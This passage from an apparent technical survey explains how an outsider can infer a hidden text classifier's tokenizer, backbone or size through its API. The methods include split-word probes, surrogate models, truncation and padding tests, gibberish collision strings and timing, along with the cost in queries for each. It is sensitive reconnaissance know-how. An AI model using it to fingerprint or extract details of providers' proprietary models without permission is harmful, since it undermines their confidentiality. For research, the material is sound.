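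*ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) reports that splitting words had a slight negative effect on BERT in a fill-in-the-blank task, significant for 4 of 11 sentence templates. But *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) reports that BERT's estimates of how similar two words are tended to be more accurate when the words had more pieces. An outsider therefore can't assume that a split will change a sentiment score, or know in advance which way it would move.

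The choice of word makes a large difference. *Adv-BERT* (2020) describes a test of uncased BERT on SST, a collection of sentences from movie reviews, with one misspelled word in each. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 69.0% when the typo was in the word with the most influence on the output, but only to 91.7% when it was in the word with the least. A survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), reports a 30% loss of accuracy for RoBERTa in sentiment analysis under artificial misspellings. A typo changes the spelling as well as the split, so these results don't isolate the effect of splitting, but they suggest that a split probe should go in a word that carries the sentiment.

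Nobody appears to have published a trial of split probes on a classifier's scores, even in the work on detectors of AI-written text. The closest study, *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and Fang, 2025), probes classifiers that return only an undocumented label. It aims to work out what each label means, not which tokenizer or backbone the classifier uses.

### Calibrating with surrogates

Without published figures, the outsider has to measure how each candidate tokenizer affects the score. For each tokenizer, they download a model that uses it and fine-tune that model on public reviews to create a surrogate, a local stand-in for the hidden classifier. They then run every probe through every surrogate and count how often the score changes by more than a set threshold.

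One surrogate per candidate isn't enough, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new head. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, varying only the seed that fixes these choices. On the sentiment task SST-2, two runs agreed on the label for 98.1% of texts on average. On one version of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they agreed on only 71.8%. Agreement on probes would probably be lower than the sentiment figure, because most reviews are clearly positive or negative and the best probes, for reasons given below, are neither.

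Ten surrogates give only a rough estimate of the probability that a surrogate reacts to a probe. If nine react, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to nearly 1. If two react, it runs from about 0.03 to 0.56, so the two intervals just overlap. With 100 surrogates and the same proportions, the intervals narrow to 0.82–0.95 and 0.13–0.29. Fine-tuning 100 surrogates the size of BERT could take about four days on one specialized processor. The surrogates should also include different models that share the tokenizer, such as BERT and DistilBERT, because the hidden backbone could be any of them.

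The outsider should fix the threshold before looking at the API's answers and test it on surrogates that played no part in choosing it. The separate test matters because a related method based on token counts, described in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), was perfect in development but recognized only half the eligible matching pairs in a fresh sample. The paper also recommends keeping an uninformative measurement separate from an observed difference. For a split probe, an input the API rejects therefore shouldn't count as "no change".

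### From changes to odds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe visibly changes the score with probability 0.9 if the classifier uses candidate A, which splits the word, and 0.2 if it uses candidate B, which keeps it whole. A change is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as probable under A. If five independent probes all produce a change, the evidence favours A by

(0.9/0.2)⁵ = 4.5⁵ ≈ 1,845 to 1

This figure, the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds the outsider started with. Someone who initially thought B ten times as likely as A would end up at about 185 to 1 in favour of A. Unchanged scores are evidence for B, because they are eight times as probable under B (0.8 against 0.1). With four changes out of five, the likelihood ratio would therefore be only about 51 to 1 in favour of A, and with three out of five it would be 1.4 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

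Counting changes discards information about their size, but using the size is risky. Suppose the surrogates' changes follow bell curves centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. A single change of 0.5 would then favor A by about 30,000 to 1. That ratio depends almost entirely on how rare very large changes are under B, and a few dozen surrogates are too few to measure that rarity.

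A classifier that reacts strongly to every edit would also produce five changes out of five. The outsider can guard against this by adding five probes that B splits and A keeps whole. If the probabilities are reversed for the new probes, ten changes out of ten give 4.5⁵ × (1/4.5)⁵ = 1, which favours neither candidate.

**Correlated probes.** The figure of 1,845 to 1 also depends on the five probes being independent. They might not be if they share a base sentence, or if the hidden classifier was trained on carefully edited text and changes its score for anything unusual. Suppose that, with some probability, a shared cause makes either all five probes change the score or none of them, and that otherwise they respond independently. Each probe on its own still changes the score with probability 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B.

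| Probability of a shared response | Odds for A after five changes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,845 to 1 |
| 1% | 256 to 1 |
| 10% | 31 to 1 |
| 50% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 100% | 4.5 to 1 |

The odds fall so quickly because five independent changes have a probability of only 0.2⁵ under B, or about 1 in 3,000. A shared cause that operates only 1% of the time produces five changes in 1 case out of 500, so it soon accounts for most of the cases in which five changes occur under B.

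Varying the words and base sentences reduces the correlation between probes, and the outsider can use the surrogates to measure how much remains. Suppose the score changes on all five probes for 59 of 100 surrogates for A and for none of 100 for B. B's true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the data support odds of roughly 20 to 1 without assuming that the probes are independent. Confirming odds of 1,845 to 1 this way would take thousands of surrogates.

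A likelihood ratio compares only the candidates it includes. Suppose the hidden classifier uses a third tokenizer, C, under which each probe has a 0.7 probability of changing the score. All five probes would then change the score about 17% of the time, and an outsider comparing only A and B would find a ratio of 1,845 to 1 in favor of A. If the outsider also considered C, the ratio of A to C would be only 3.5 to 1.

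More probes make the error worse unless the outsider also checks whether the favoured candidate fits the results. With 50 independent probes, C would typically produce about 35 changes. That result favours A over B by about two billion to 1. But A would typically produce about 45 changes, with 35 or fewer occurring less than once in 10,000 tries. The outsider should conclude that A and B are both wrong, or that the surrogates are poor copies of the hidden classifier.

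### Why identical requests return different scores

A small change in score may have nothing to do with the probe. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. Each token's value fluctuated around a steady average.

Part of the cause is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes an example where two orders of addition give different results in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, but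 the same result in a 32-bit format.

The order varies because servers process requests from several customers together, in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the processor divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can produce different numbers at busy and quiet times. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies this varying load as the primary reason nearly all hosted language models give inconsistent results. The effect occurs on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. A common older explanation is that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this incomplete, because the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. The customer has no control over which other requests are in the batch.

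*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the effect by running four open models 50 times per setting on four kinds of chip, with other prompts in the batch. For about 90% of the token probabilities tracked, the highest and lowest of the 50 values differed by less than 0.0001, but for about 1% the gap reached 0.05. Larger batches produced more noise. Model size made little difference across four versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. All these models generate text, so an outsider would have to measure a classifier's noise by sending it the same input many times.

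Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.0005, the average of five has a standard error of 0.0005/√5, or about 0.0002, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error √2 times larger, or about 0.0003. A change of 0.001 would then be about three standard errors and so probably real. But the noise could be much larger. If the highest and lowest of 50 runs differ by 0.05 and the scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.011. The difference between two averages of five would then have a standard error of about 0.007, and only changes of about 0.02 or more would stand out.

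Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test, which assumes no particular shape for the noise. Applied to a split probe, the test pools the ten scores, divides them into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways, and counts how often the gap between the averages is at least as large as the observed one. If every score for one input is higher than every score for the other, only 2 of the 252 divisions produce such a gap, so chance alone would produce one 0.8% of the time. The same test can show whether a difference on a collision pair is real.

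The provider may also replace the model partway through. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 model endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues flagged 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. The outsider should therefore alternate the two inputs in a pair instead of sending all the repeats of one first, because a change of model between the two batches could look like an effect of the probe.

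### Why the base text should score near 0.5

In a two-way classifier, a split changes the score *p* by changing *z*, the number before squeezing. The slope of the score is

d*p*/d*z* = *p*(1 − *p*)

The slope of the score with respect to the logit *z* is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99, about 25 times smaller. If a split raises *z* by 0.1, a score of 0.500 becomes 0.525, but a score of 0.990 becomes only 0.991. A mixed review such as "The acting is wonderful but the plot is dull" is therefore a better base text than an enthusiastic one.

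Scores near 0.5 are more useful mainly because rounding hides less of the change there. Fu and colleagues found that the noise in the models' raw outputs, before the squeezing step, was about equally large at every probability. After squeezing, it was negligible near 0 and 1 and largest in the middle. Squeezing changes the effect of a split in the same way, so both are about 25 times larger at 0.5 than at 0.99, and their ratio stays the same. If an API returns many digits, the outsider can undo the squeezing with *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and compare changes at any score. The scores of 0.981 and 0.977 in the earlier case pair differ by about 0.2 in *z*, about the same as the difference between 0.50 and 0.55.

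Rounding to two decimals hides most changes much smaller than 0.01. For example, 0.5012 and 0.5042 both appear as 0.50. If the base text's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounding points, a change of 0.003 alters the displayed score about 30% of the time. Repeating the request rarely helps when the noise is much smaller than the rounding step, because nearly every repeat rounds to the same number. A new base text gives another chance, because its score will fall somewhere else in the step. The outsider needs to round the surrogates' scores in the same way, or they will overestimate how often each candidate should produce a visible change. Providers can round more coarsely as a defence.

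### When the API returns only a label

If the decision threshold is 0.5 and a split raises *z* by 0.1, the split changes the label from "negative" to "positive" only if the base text scores between about 0.475 and 0.5. For any other text, the label stays the same and the outsider learns nothing.

There is evidence from text generators that such inputs can be very sensitive. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most probable start of the answer. They worked at or near temperature zero, a setting that should make a model always choose its most probable token. Their analysis shows that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any change in the model's weights becomes easy to detect from a prompt with a tie, while a prompt with a single most probable token becomes useless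 for detecting small changes. In theory exact ties should almost never occur, but limited precision and noise produce them in practice.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent each prompt three times and kept those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 live endpoints. In tests on open models, they compared five border inputs, sampled three times each, with stored results from the original model. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

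Chauvin and colleagues sent the same prompt before and after a model changed, whereas a split probe compares two inputs to one model. Their results still support working near a boundary. But border inputs for one model were hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for a different model (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no relation). They carried over better between providers serving the same model (2.40). A text on a surrogate's boundary is therefore probably not on the hidden classifier's, so the outsider has to find boundary texts through the API itself.

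With a two-way classifier, the outsider can find a text near the boundary between labels fairly quickly. They take a positive and a negative review of equal length and replace the words of one with those of the other, one at a time. If this takes 16 steps, a binary search finds two neighbouring versions with different labels in four queries. These still differ by a whole word, which may move *z* by much more than 0.1, so the outsider needs further small edits to get closer. If each boundary text took 30 queries, 20 probes would use 600, or three days of Fiddler's free allowance, before the outsider had tested any splits.

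## Experiments that recover a tokenizer from where the input is cut off

When a tokenizer splits a word into two tokens instead of one, a classifier's score may hardly change, but the input always gets one token longer. The extra token matters when the text nearly fills the context window, the largest number of tokens a model reads at once. Many services cut off whatever doesn't fit, and if the cut removes an important sentence, the output can change completely. In September 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues used this effect to recover the entire vocabulary of GPT-2, apparently the first demonstration of its kind. GPT-2 generates text, and nobody appears to have published the same test on a classifier, but the same arithmetic applies to classifiers.

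### Counting tokens with padding

The test prompt consists of a fact, "My favorite color is red.", followed by padding and then an unfinished sentence, "My favorite color is". If the whole prompt fits in the window, most language models continue with "red". If the padding is too long, the system drops tokens from the start of the prompt, including the fact, and nothing left in the prompt favors "red". The answer therefore shows whether the padding fitted.

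Debenedetti and colleagues test whether a string is a single token by filling the padding with 3*N*/4 copies of it, where *N* is the window size in tokens. If the string is one token, the padding takes up 3*N*/4 tokens and leaves a quarter of the window for the fact and the question. If it is two tokens, the padding takes up 3*N*/2 tokens, which exceeds the window. GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens, so 768 copies would occupy either 768 or 1,536 tokens. Any number of copies above half the window size works, as long as single-token copies leave room for the rest of the prompt.

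Because byte-pair encoding builds every token by joining two shorter ones, a search for the whole vocabulary can start from single bytes and test pairs. With the toy vocabulary from Hugging Face's course, it would find "ug" first and then "hug". Each new token creates more pairs to test, so the number of queries grows quickly. Finding GPT-2's two-byte tokens took 35,532 queries, and finding all tokens of up to ten bytes, about 90% of the vocabulary, took 391 million. The complete search took 819,869,857, with more than half used to find the last tenth of the tokens. At Fiddler's free allowance of 200 requests a day, the complete search would take about 11,000 years.

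The search can mistake a string for a single token when tokens span the boundaries between its copies. For example, if the vocabulary contains "ug" but not "gu", the tokenizer splits "gugugu" into "g", "ug", "ug" and "u". That is only one token more than the number of copies, so "gu" would wrongly pass. The search could also miss tokens in a Unigram vocabulary, where pruning can remove the parts of a long piece but keep the piece itself.

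Debenedetti and colleagues also ran a version that needs far fewer queries and works out how GPT-2 splits a chosen text. For "hello", it tests "he", "el" and "ll" but not "ho", because "h" and "o" are not adjacent in the word. On Wikipedia text, it needed about 30,000 queries per megabyte on average. The rate fell as the text grew longer, presumably because later passages mostly repeat words already tested.

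Rando and Tramèr later used an even easier method to see how a text generator tokenizes text. In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, they asked Claude 3 to repeat a string and watched the answer arrive one token at a time. This doesn't work on a classifier, because it doesn't generate text.

### Why a list of candidates saves queries

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest using the version with fewer queries to check whether a model uses another model's tokenizer, for example in a licensing dispute. This check is close to identifying a classifier's backbone, and it needs far fewer queries than recovering an unknown vocabulary. The full search has to test hundreds of millions of pairs because the searcher doesn't know in advance which are tokens. An outsider who has the candidates' tokenizer files can count the tokens in any string locally and query only the strings on which the candidates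 disagree. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of seven candidates if each answer halves the list, and at most six are needed if each removes one candidate. Running the complete padded input through each tokenizer also accounts for any joining between copies of the string.

Some tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are especially useful for identifying it, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", two Reddit usernames that probably appeared very often in the training data. RoBERTa splits text the same way as GPT-2, so these names are single tokens there too. A tokenizer trained on other data would probably split each name into several tokens. If ten such unusual strings all turn out to be single tokens, the hidden tokenizer is almost certainly GPT-2's or a copy of it, even if the outsider's list of candidates is incomplete.

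### A version for classifiers

Although a classifier can't name a color, its score can show whether it read a particular sentence. That sentence has to go at whichever end of the input the service cuts off. In the original experiment, GPT-2 lost the start of the prompt, but a classifier will more often lose the end of its input because *tokenizers 0.22.2* cuts from the right by default.

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads 512 tokens, of which two are the start and end markers, leaving 510 for the text. The outsider sends 300 copies of a word followed by "The film was wonderful", and then the same padding followed by "The film was dreadful". If the tokenizer keeps the padding word whole, each input takes up about 304 tokens and the classifier reads the ending. If the tokenizer splits the word in two, the padding alone takes up 600 tokens. The service then cuts the text partway through the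 padding, and the score falls back to its value for the padding alone. With invented scores, the results might be:

| Input | Word is one token | Word is two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Padding alone | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Padding, then "The film was wonderful" | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Padding, then "The film was dreadful" | 0.23 | 0.49 |

If a tokenizer splits the word, truncation leaves the three inputs with the same tokens. Any two of them are then a collision pair, and a real difference between their scores rules that tokenizer out. This works even for the lossless tokenizers of RoBERTa and Llama 3, which shorter collision pairs can't rule out. It also works well with an API that returns only a label, because a whole sentence is much more likely than a split word to move the score across the threshold.

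A tie is weaker evidence here too, because the classifier may have processed the ending without its score changing after 300 copies of an unrelated word. This is more likely if the classifier averages the vectors of all its tokens before scoring, since the ending supplies only four of about 304 tokens.

**Finding the cutoff.** The reasoning also assumes that the outsider knows where the service cuts the text. For example, 150 copies of "SolidGoldMagikarp" take about 150 tokens with RoBERTa's tokenizer, but 750 with Llama 3's if it splits the name into five pieces. With a cutoff of 510 tokens, Llama 3 would be ruled out if the classifier's output differed between the two endings. But Llama 3 can read at least 8,192 tokens, and if the service allowed that many, the ending would fit under either tokenizer, so a difference in output would not distinguish them.

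The outsider can measure the cutoff first, using padding made from a common word such as "film" that every candidate reads as one token. In the 510-token example, the two endings produce different scores with 506 copies of the word but not with 507. If the cutoff could be anywhere up to 8,192 tokens, a binary search finds it in 13 steps, or 26 requests, since each step tests both endings. The outsider should also check the counts on either side of the result. A gap between the scores that disappears from one copy to the next suggests a cut, while a gap that shrinks gradually suggests that the padding is diluting the ending's effect.

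Once the cutoff is known, two probes can separate RoBERTa from Llama 3. One uses the Reddit username, and the other uses a word that Llama 3 keeps whole but RoBERTa splits into enough pieces to push the input past the cutoff. A difference on the first probe rules out Llama 3, and a difference on the second rules out RoBERTa. The search and both probes take 30 requests, or 150 if the outsider sends each input five times to average out noise.

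The same method can count the tokens in any short text. The outsider puts the text before the copies of "film" and looks for the new cutoff. If 490 copies fit instead of 506, the text takes up 16 tokens. Some APIs report token counts, which makes the search unnecessary.

### What happens to input that is too long

The provider decides whether a service cuts long text. According to Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation*, its tokenizers cut text only when the developer turns truncation on. Without truncation, a long text can make a request fail, as a developer using FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial writing, found in the forum thread *Text Length FinBert*. The suggested fix was to turn on truncation. Someone later replied that this discards the excess text but is rarely a problem, because the first 512 tokens are often enough to determine the class.

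Silently truncating input has since become the default in at least one widely used server program, Hugging Face's Text Embeddings Inference. Its change notes, *Releases*, list automatic truncation as the default from version 1.9.0.

A service that rejects long text can reveal more than one that truncates it. If Fiddler enforces its 4,096-token cap with the backbone's own tokenizer, 3,072 copies of a word would be accepted if the word is one token and rejected if it is two. One request would be enough to find out, without a deciding sentence, and noise in the score wouldn't matter. Error messages can reveal even more when they include the input's exact length, which was 639 tokens in the *Text Length FinBert* thread and 785 for an embedding model in *I'm getting max 512 tokens error for BAAI bge-large-en-v1.5*.

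### Chunks, size limits and long windows

A provider can avoid cutting off long text by processing it in overlapping chunks. *SusFactor*, the documentation of a commercial security classifier from 0DIN, describes chunks of 510 tokens, with neighboring chunks sharing 50. The classifier scores each chunk separately and uses the highest score.

Suppose a sentiment service did the same. If the input were 300 copies of a two-token word followed by "The film was wonderful", the first chunk would contain only padding. The second would contain the last 140 tokens of padding and the whole ending, and the service would return that chunk's high score. The positive ending would count under both tokenizers, so the simple test would fail.

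Taking the highest chunk score still leaves a way to tell whether the padding word is one token or two. If it is one token, everything fits in a single chunk, and "dreadful" and "dull" can produce different low scores. If it is two tokens, the first chunk still scores 0.49 and a lower score in the second doesn't change the result, so both endings return 0.49. Averaging the chunk scores would remove this exact tie. An outsider would also need to work out the chunk sizes, which 0DIN doesn't publish for its hosted version.

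A limit on request size can also stop the test if the text it allows is too short to fill the classifier's window. AWS's *Guidelines and quotas* gives a maximum of 5 KB per document for sentiment analysis in Amazon Comprehend, its text-analysis service. That is enough for 300 copies of a word of up to 15 letters, so the limit wouldn't protect a classifier with a 512-token window. But it would protect one with an 8,192-token window and a byte-level tokenizer, because each token covers at least one byte.

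Microsoft's *data limits* restrict most of its ready-made text-analysis features to 5,120 characters when the customer waits for the answer and about 125,000 when the service processes the request in the background. A five-letter word that splits into two tokens must be repeated just over 4,096 times to overflow an 8,192-token window. With spaces, that takes about 25,000 characters, which only the background limit allows. But the limits count characters rather than bytes, and a rare symbol can take four bytes and up to four byte-level tokens. A text of 5,120 such symbols could therefore produce as many as 20,480 tokens, enough to overflow the window.

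Very long windows make the test harder to run and less reliable. Overflowing a 128,000-token window would take more than 64,000 copies of a two-token word, and a single sentence after that much padding might not affect the score even if the classifier read it. But a service may cut the text long before the model's own limit. Hugging Face's server cuts at the model's maximum or the operator's limit on tokens per batch, whichever is lower. Hugging Face's *CLI arguments* gives a default batch limit of 16,384 tokens and a default maximum request size of 2 MB, which is ample for the padding. A developer who expects short reviews might set the cutoff at 512 tokens whatever the backbone, and the 300-copy test would then work on a model with a very long window.

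## Experiments that identify a hidden model without using its tokenizer

Uncased BERT base and uncased BERT large use the same tokenizer, so a tokenizer probe can't distinguish them. Classifiers built on them still give different scores because the models' weights differ. Several research groups have used differences like this to identify a hidden model or infer its properties without examining its tokenizer. One group tested text classifiers and correctly identified the model behind 14 of 24 services.

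### Learning to recognize a model from its answers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) treated identifying a hidden model as an ordinary machine learning problem. It trained thousands of small image classifiers, recorded each one's answers to the same 100 images, and trained a second network, the metamodel, to predict from those answers how a classifier was built.

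The classifiers recognized handwritten digits, a task for which one network takes about five minutes to train. They differed in 12 attributes, such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the portion of the data used. The metamodel was trained on 5,000 classifiers and tested on 1,000 others. Its average accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 34.9% for guessing. For two of the attributes, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The metamodel was 94.9% accurate at detecting max pooling, a step that shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small patch, but only 54.0% accurate at detecting whether a classifier combined several networks. The second result suggests that the averaged services described earlier would be hard to recognize this way.

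The metamodel achieved these results using the probabilities of all ten digits. Its accuracy was 69.7% when it saw only a ranking of the digits, and 39.5%, not much better than guessing, when it saw only the top digit. It did better with only the least likely digit (54.4%), because good classifiers nearly always agree on the right digit but not on the least likely one.

A well-chosen input can partly make up for an output that carries little information. Oh and colleagues optimized a single image so that digit classifiers with max pooling would tend to classify it as a "1" and those without it as a "0". The label from that one query then predicted with 94.8% accuracy whether a classifier used max pooling. Optimizing all 100 images together with the metamodel, using full probabilities, raised the average accuracy over the 12 attributes to 80.1%.

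They also tried to identify the family of 19 larger, publicly available image classifiers. In each trial, the metamodel had to match five unseen models, one from each of five families, to their families. It was right 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. These classifiers have no tokenizer, so a model's outputs can evidently reveal its family without one.

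The metamodel works best when its training examples resemble the hidden model. After training on digit classifiers with two or three layers of each main type, it kept 77% of its advantage over guessing when tested on classifiers with four. *DREAM* (2024) describes a metamodel that looks for features common to models trained on different kinds of data, so the outsider doesn't need to match the hidden model's training data.

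### Crafting texts for each candidate

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to identifying a text classifier's backbone, in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*. They built 24 text classification services by combining six encoders with four datasets. The encoders were BERT base and large, Google's T5 small and base, RoBERTa base, and the text half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches text with images. The attacker saw only the services' labels, but could get the vector each of the six encoders produced for any text.

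Suppose the attacker wants to test for BERT base and starts with the phrase "dull film". They search for a string of gibberish that BERT base turns into nearly the same vector as the phrase. The search builds the string one character at a time until it has 16 characters. At each step, it tries 16 random next characters for each of the 150 best strings so far, then keeps the 150 new strings whose vectors are closest to the phrase's. The attacker then sends both the phrase and the gibberish to the hidden service. If the service uses BERT base, the two should usually get the same label. If it uses another encoder, the gibberish's vector will probably be unrelated to the phrase's, so a match is less likely.

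This pair is like a collision pair, but the match comes after tokenization: the candidate produces nearly the same vector for both texts instead of exactly the same tokens. Because the match is only approximate, the attacker can't rule out a candidate from one pair with different labels and needs many pairs. Fu, Sun and colleagues made 20 strings for each of 20 phrases, or 400 per candidate, and counted how many got the same label as their phrase. For a service that used BERT base to sort questions into categories, 63.75% of BERT base's strings matched their phrase's label, compared with 27% to 35% for the other candidates.

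To decide whether the top candidate stood out, they computed

*z* = (candidate's score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

and named a candidate only if it alone had a *z* above 1.7. With six candidates, *z* can never exceed 5/√6, or about 2.04, so the winner has to be well clear of the rest. In the example, BERT base reached 2.00.

This rule identified the correct encoder for 14 of the 24 services and gave no answer for the other 10. Random guessing would be right for about four. When the researchers removed the correct encoder from the list for the six services that used movie reviews (SST-5), the rule gave no answer for any of them.

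Most of the missing answers arise because the rule names a model only when its score stands out. According to the published scores, choosing the highest-scoring candidate would have been right for 22 services and wrong for one, and the remaining service had a tie. One of the services left without an answer used BERT base to sort news articles. BERT base scored 59.25% and BERT large scored 57.00%, too close for either to stand out.

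The search for gibberish didn't use the candidates' tokenizers, but the encoders did, so differences in tokenization may have helped to separate them. Those differences can't fully identify the encoder, because the two T5 models share a tokenizer, as do the two BERT models if both are uncased. That leaves four groups, and knowing the group would supply on average 1.9 of the 2.6 bits needed to pick one of six equally likely encoders. The remaining 0.7 bits must come from other differences between the models.

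Fu, Sun and colleagues also tested four public text-to-image generators. The six candidate text encoders came from CLIP and its open reimplementation, OpenCLIP, which use the same vocabulary, so a tokenizer probe could not have distinguished them. The method correctly identified the encoder in all four generators, but it compared whole images, which contain far more information than a classifier's label.

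Preparing the strings took up to 15.4 million queries per candidate and cost an estimated $215 at most. An outsider could avoid the fee by running public encoders locally, and could reuse the strings on any number of services. The hidden service would receive 2,420 requests, 400 for each of the six candidates and 20 for the phrases. Sending them within Fiddler's free allowance would take about 12 days.

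The main weakness of this evidence is that the services used the encoders unchanged and trained only a small network on top. The experiments didn't cover fine-tuned encoders, and gibberish that matches "dull film" in the public BERT may not match it in a fine-tuned copy. For one service, with BERT base and SST-5, the method failed when the network on top had only one layer, as in the simplest classification head, but succeeded when it had two, three or four.

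### Estimating a model's size

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a text generator's size instead of picking the model from a list. It estimated the width *d* (the length of the vector *h* inside the model, 768 for BERT base), the depth *L* (the number of layers) and the total number of parameters, using only the log probability of each token the model produced and the time it took to respond. Earlier attacks that estimated the width needed extra API features that most commercial providers have since restricted.

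**Width.** A generator's last step multiplies *h* by a table **W** with one row for each vocabulary entry:

**z** = **W***h*

A language model gives each possible next token a score. Suppose an outsider could collect these scores for thousands of prompts and put each prompt's scores in a row of a matrix. Every row depends on only *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension, so at most *d* rows can be independent, and the others are combinations of them. Counting the independent rows therefore reveals *d*, provided that the matrix has more than *d* rows and columns.

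The API reveals only one entry of this matrix per request, and which one depends on the token the model generates. Ellis and colleagues therefore repeated each prompt many times at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until they had seen enough of the same tokens across enough of the prompts. Strings of unusual characters, such as Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols, worked well as prompts because they made the next token very hard to predict.

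**Depth and parameters.** For long inputs, the response time *T* grows roughly as

*T* ≈ *βL*ℓ²*d* + *α*

where ℓ is the length of the input. Timing known models gives the constants *β* and *α*, and the estimate of *d* from the first stage then makes it possible to solve for *L*. To get the number of parameters, Ellis and colleagues assumed a design like Llama's, with roughly 13*d*² parameters per layer plus 2*d* for each vocabulary entry. For Llama 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096, 32 layers and about 128,000 vocabulary entries, this gives 8.0 billion.

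They tested the method on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. They don't report how well guessing would do. They rounded the estimates to multiples of 128, and a random multiple in the range they tested would be exactly right about once in 28 tries, though guessing common widths such as 4,096 would do better. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the depth and parameter estimates were off by about 50% on average. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%.

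The width estimates improved steadily with more tokens, but good ones typically took hundreds of billions. At an illustrative price of ten cents per million tokens, the median budget of about 400 billion tokens would cost $40,000. Even with about 800 billion tokens, the method greatly underestimated Llama 3.1 8B's width because it hadn't collected enough shared tokens. The timing estimates needed only about 10 million tokens and hardly improved with more.

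Little of this carries over to classifiers. A matrix of classifier scores has only one column per category, so if an API returns ten scores, the matrix has at most ten independent rows, whether the model's width is 768 or 4,096. Response times might be more useful. The product *Ld* is 12 × 768 = 9,216 for BERT base and 24 × 1,024 = 24,576 for BERT large, so the larger model should take up to 2.7 times as long on the same hardware. But the formula works best for large models and long inputs, so it may be less accurate for BERT, which has well under a billion parameters and reads at most 512 tokens.

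Ellis and colleagues also found that the Qwen 3.5 models needed different timing constants from the other models. They suggest that an attacker could first identify the model family and then estimate the model's size. A tokenizer probe might identify the family.

### How much numbers and free text reveal

An embedding model returns its whole vector to the customer, while a classifier reduces a similar vector to a score or a label. *Identifying Embedding Models from Raw Numerical Values* (Xiao, 2026), a post by the search company Jina AI, shows how much information this reduction can remove. Xiao trained a small network to read the digits of a single vector, rounded to four decimals, and identify its source from 68 options, which covered more than 25 models and the task instructions given to them. The network was right 87% of the time, compared with 1.5% for guessing. Vector length alone can't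 explain this accuracy, since 32 of the 68 options produced vectors of the same length. The network struggled mostly to distinguish different instructions given to the same model.

Exact numbers can also reveal the hardware a model runs on. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) used the small rounding differences that appear as noise in a split probe. With a known language model and 256 requests, the method distinguished 18 combinations of graphics chip, number format and calculation software with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It was much less reliable when the model was unknown, as it is for an outsider who hasn't yet identified a classifier's backbone. That test covered only four number formats, and average accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3% depending on the model, with chance at 25%.

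Free text can also identify a model, even when it contains only numbers. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 chat models, including several versions from the same families, to list 294 integers between 1 and 355 without using a random number generator. The classifier they trained named the right model 92.7% of the time from one list and 97.1% from four. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

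*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared 165 models by their one-word answers to questions such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Llama 3.3 favored 53. With up to 1,200 answers per model, matching each model to its nearest neighbor identified the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% for guessing. Bruckner expects these preferences to be affected by how a tokenizer splits the possible answers, so methods based on outputs may still depend indirectly on the tokenizer.

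Further training can prevent this test from identifying a model's origin. An Nvidia model derived from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. If Nvidia kept Llama's tokenizer, as developers usually do, a tokenizer probe would still have pointed to Llama.

### What each method needs and can identify

The table compares what an outsider must prepare, how much they must ask of the hidden model and how precise the answer can be.

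| Method | Output needed | Preparation | Requests to the hidden model | Most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision pairs | Scores | Public tokenizer files | 8 for four pairs, plus repeats | A group of tokenizers |
| Cutoff probes | Scores or labels | Public tokenizer files | 30 to 150 in the earlier example | A tokenizer |
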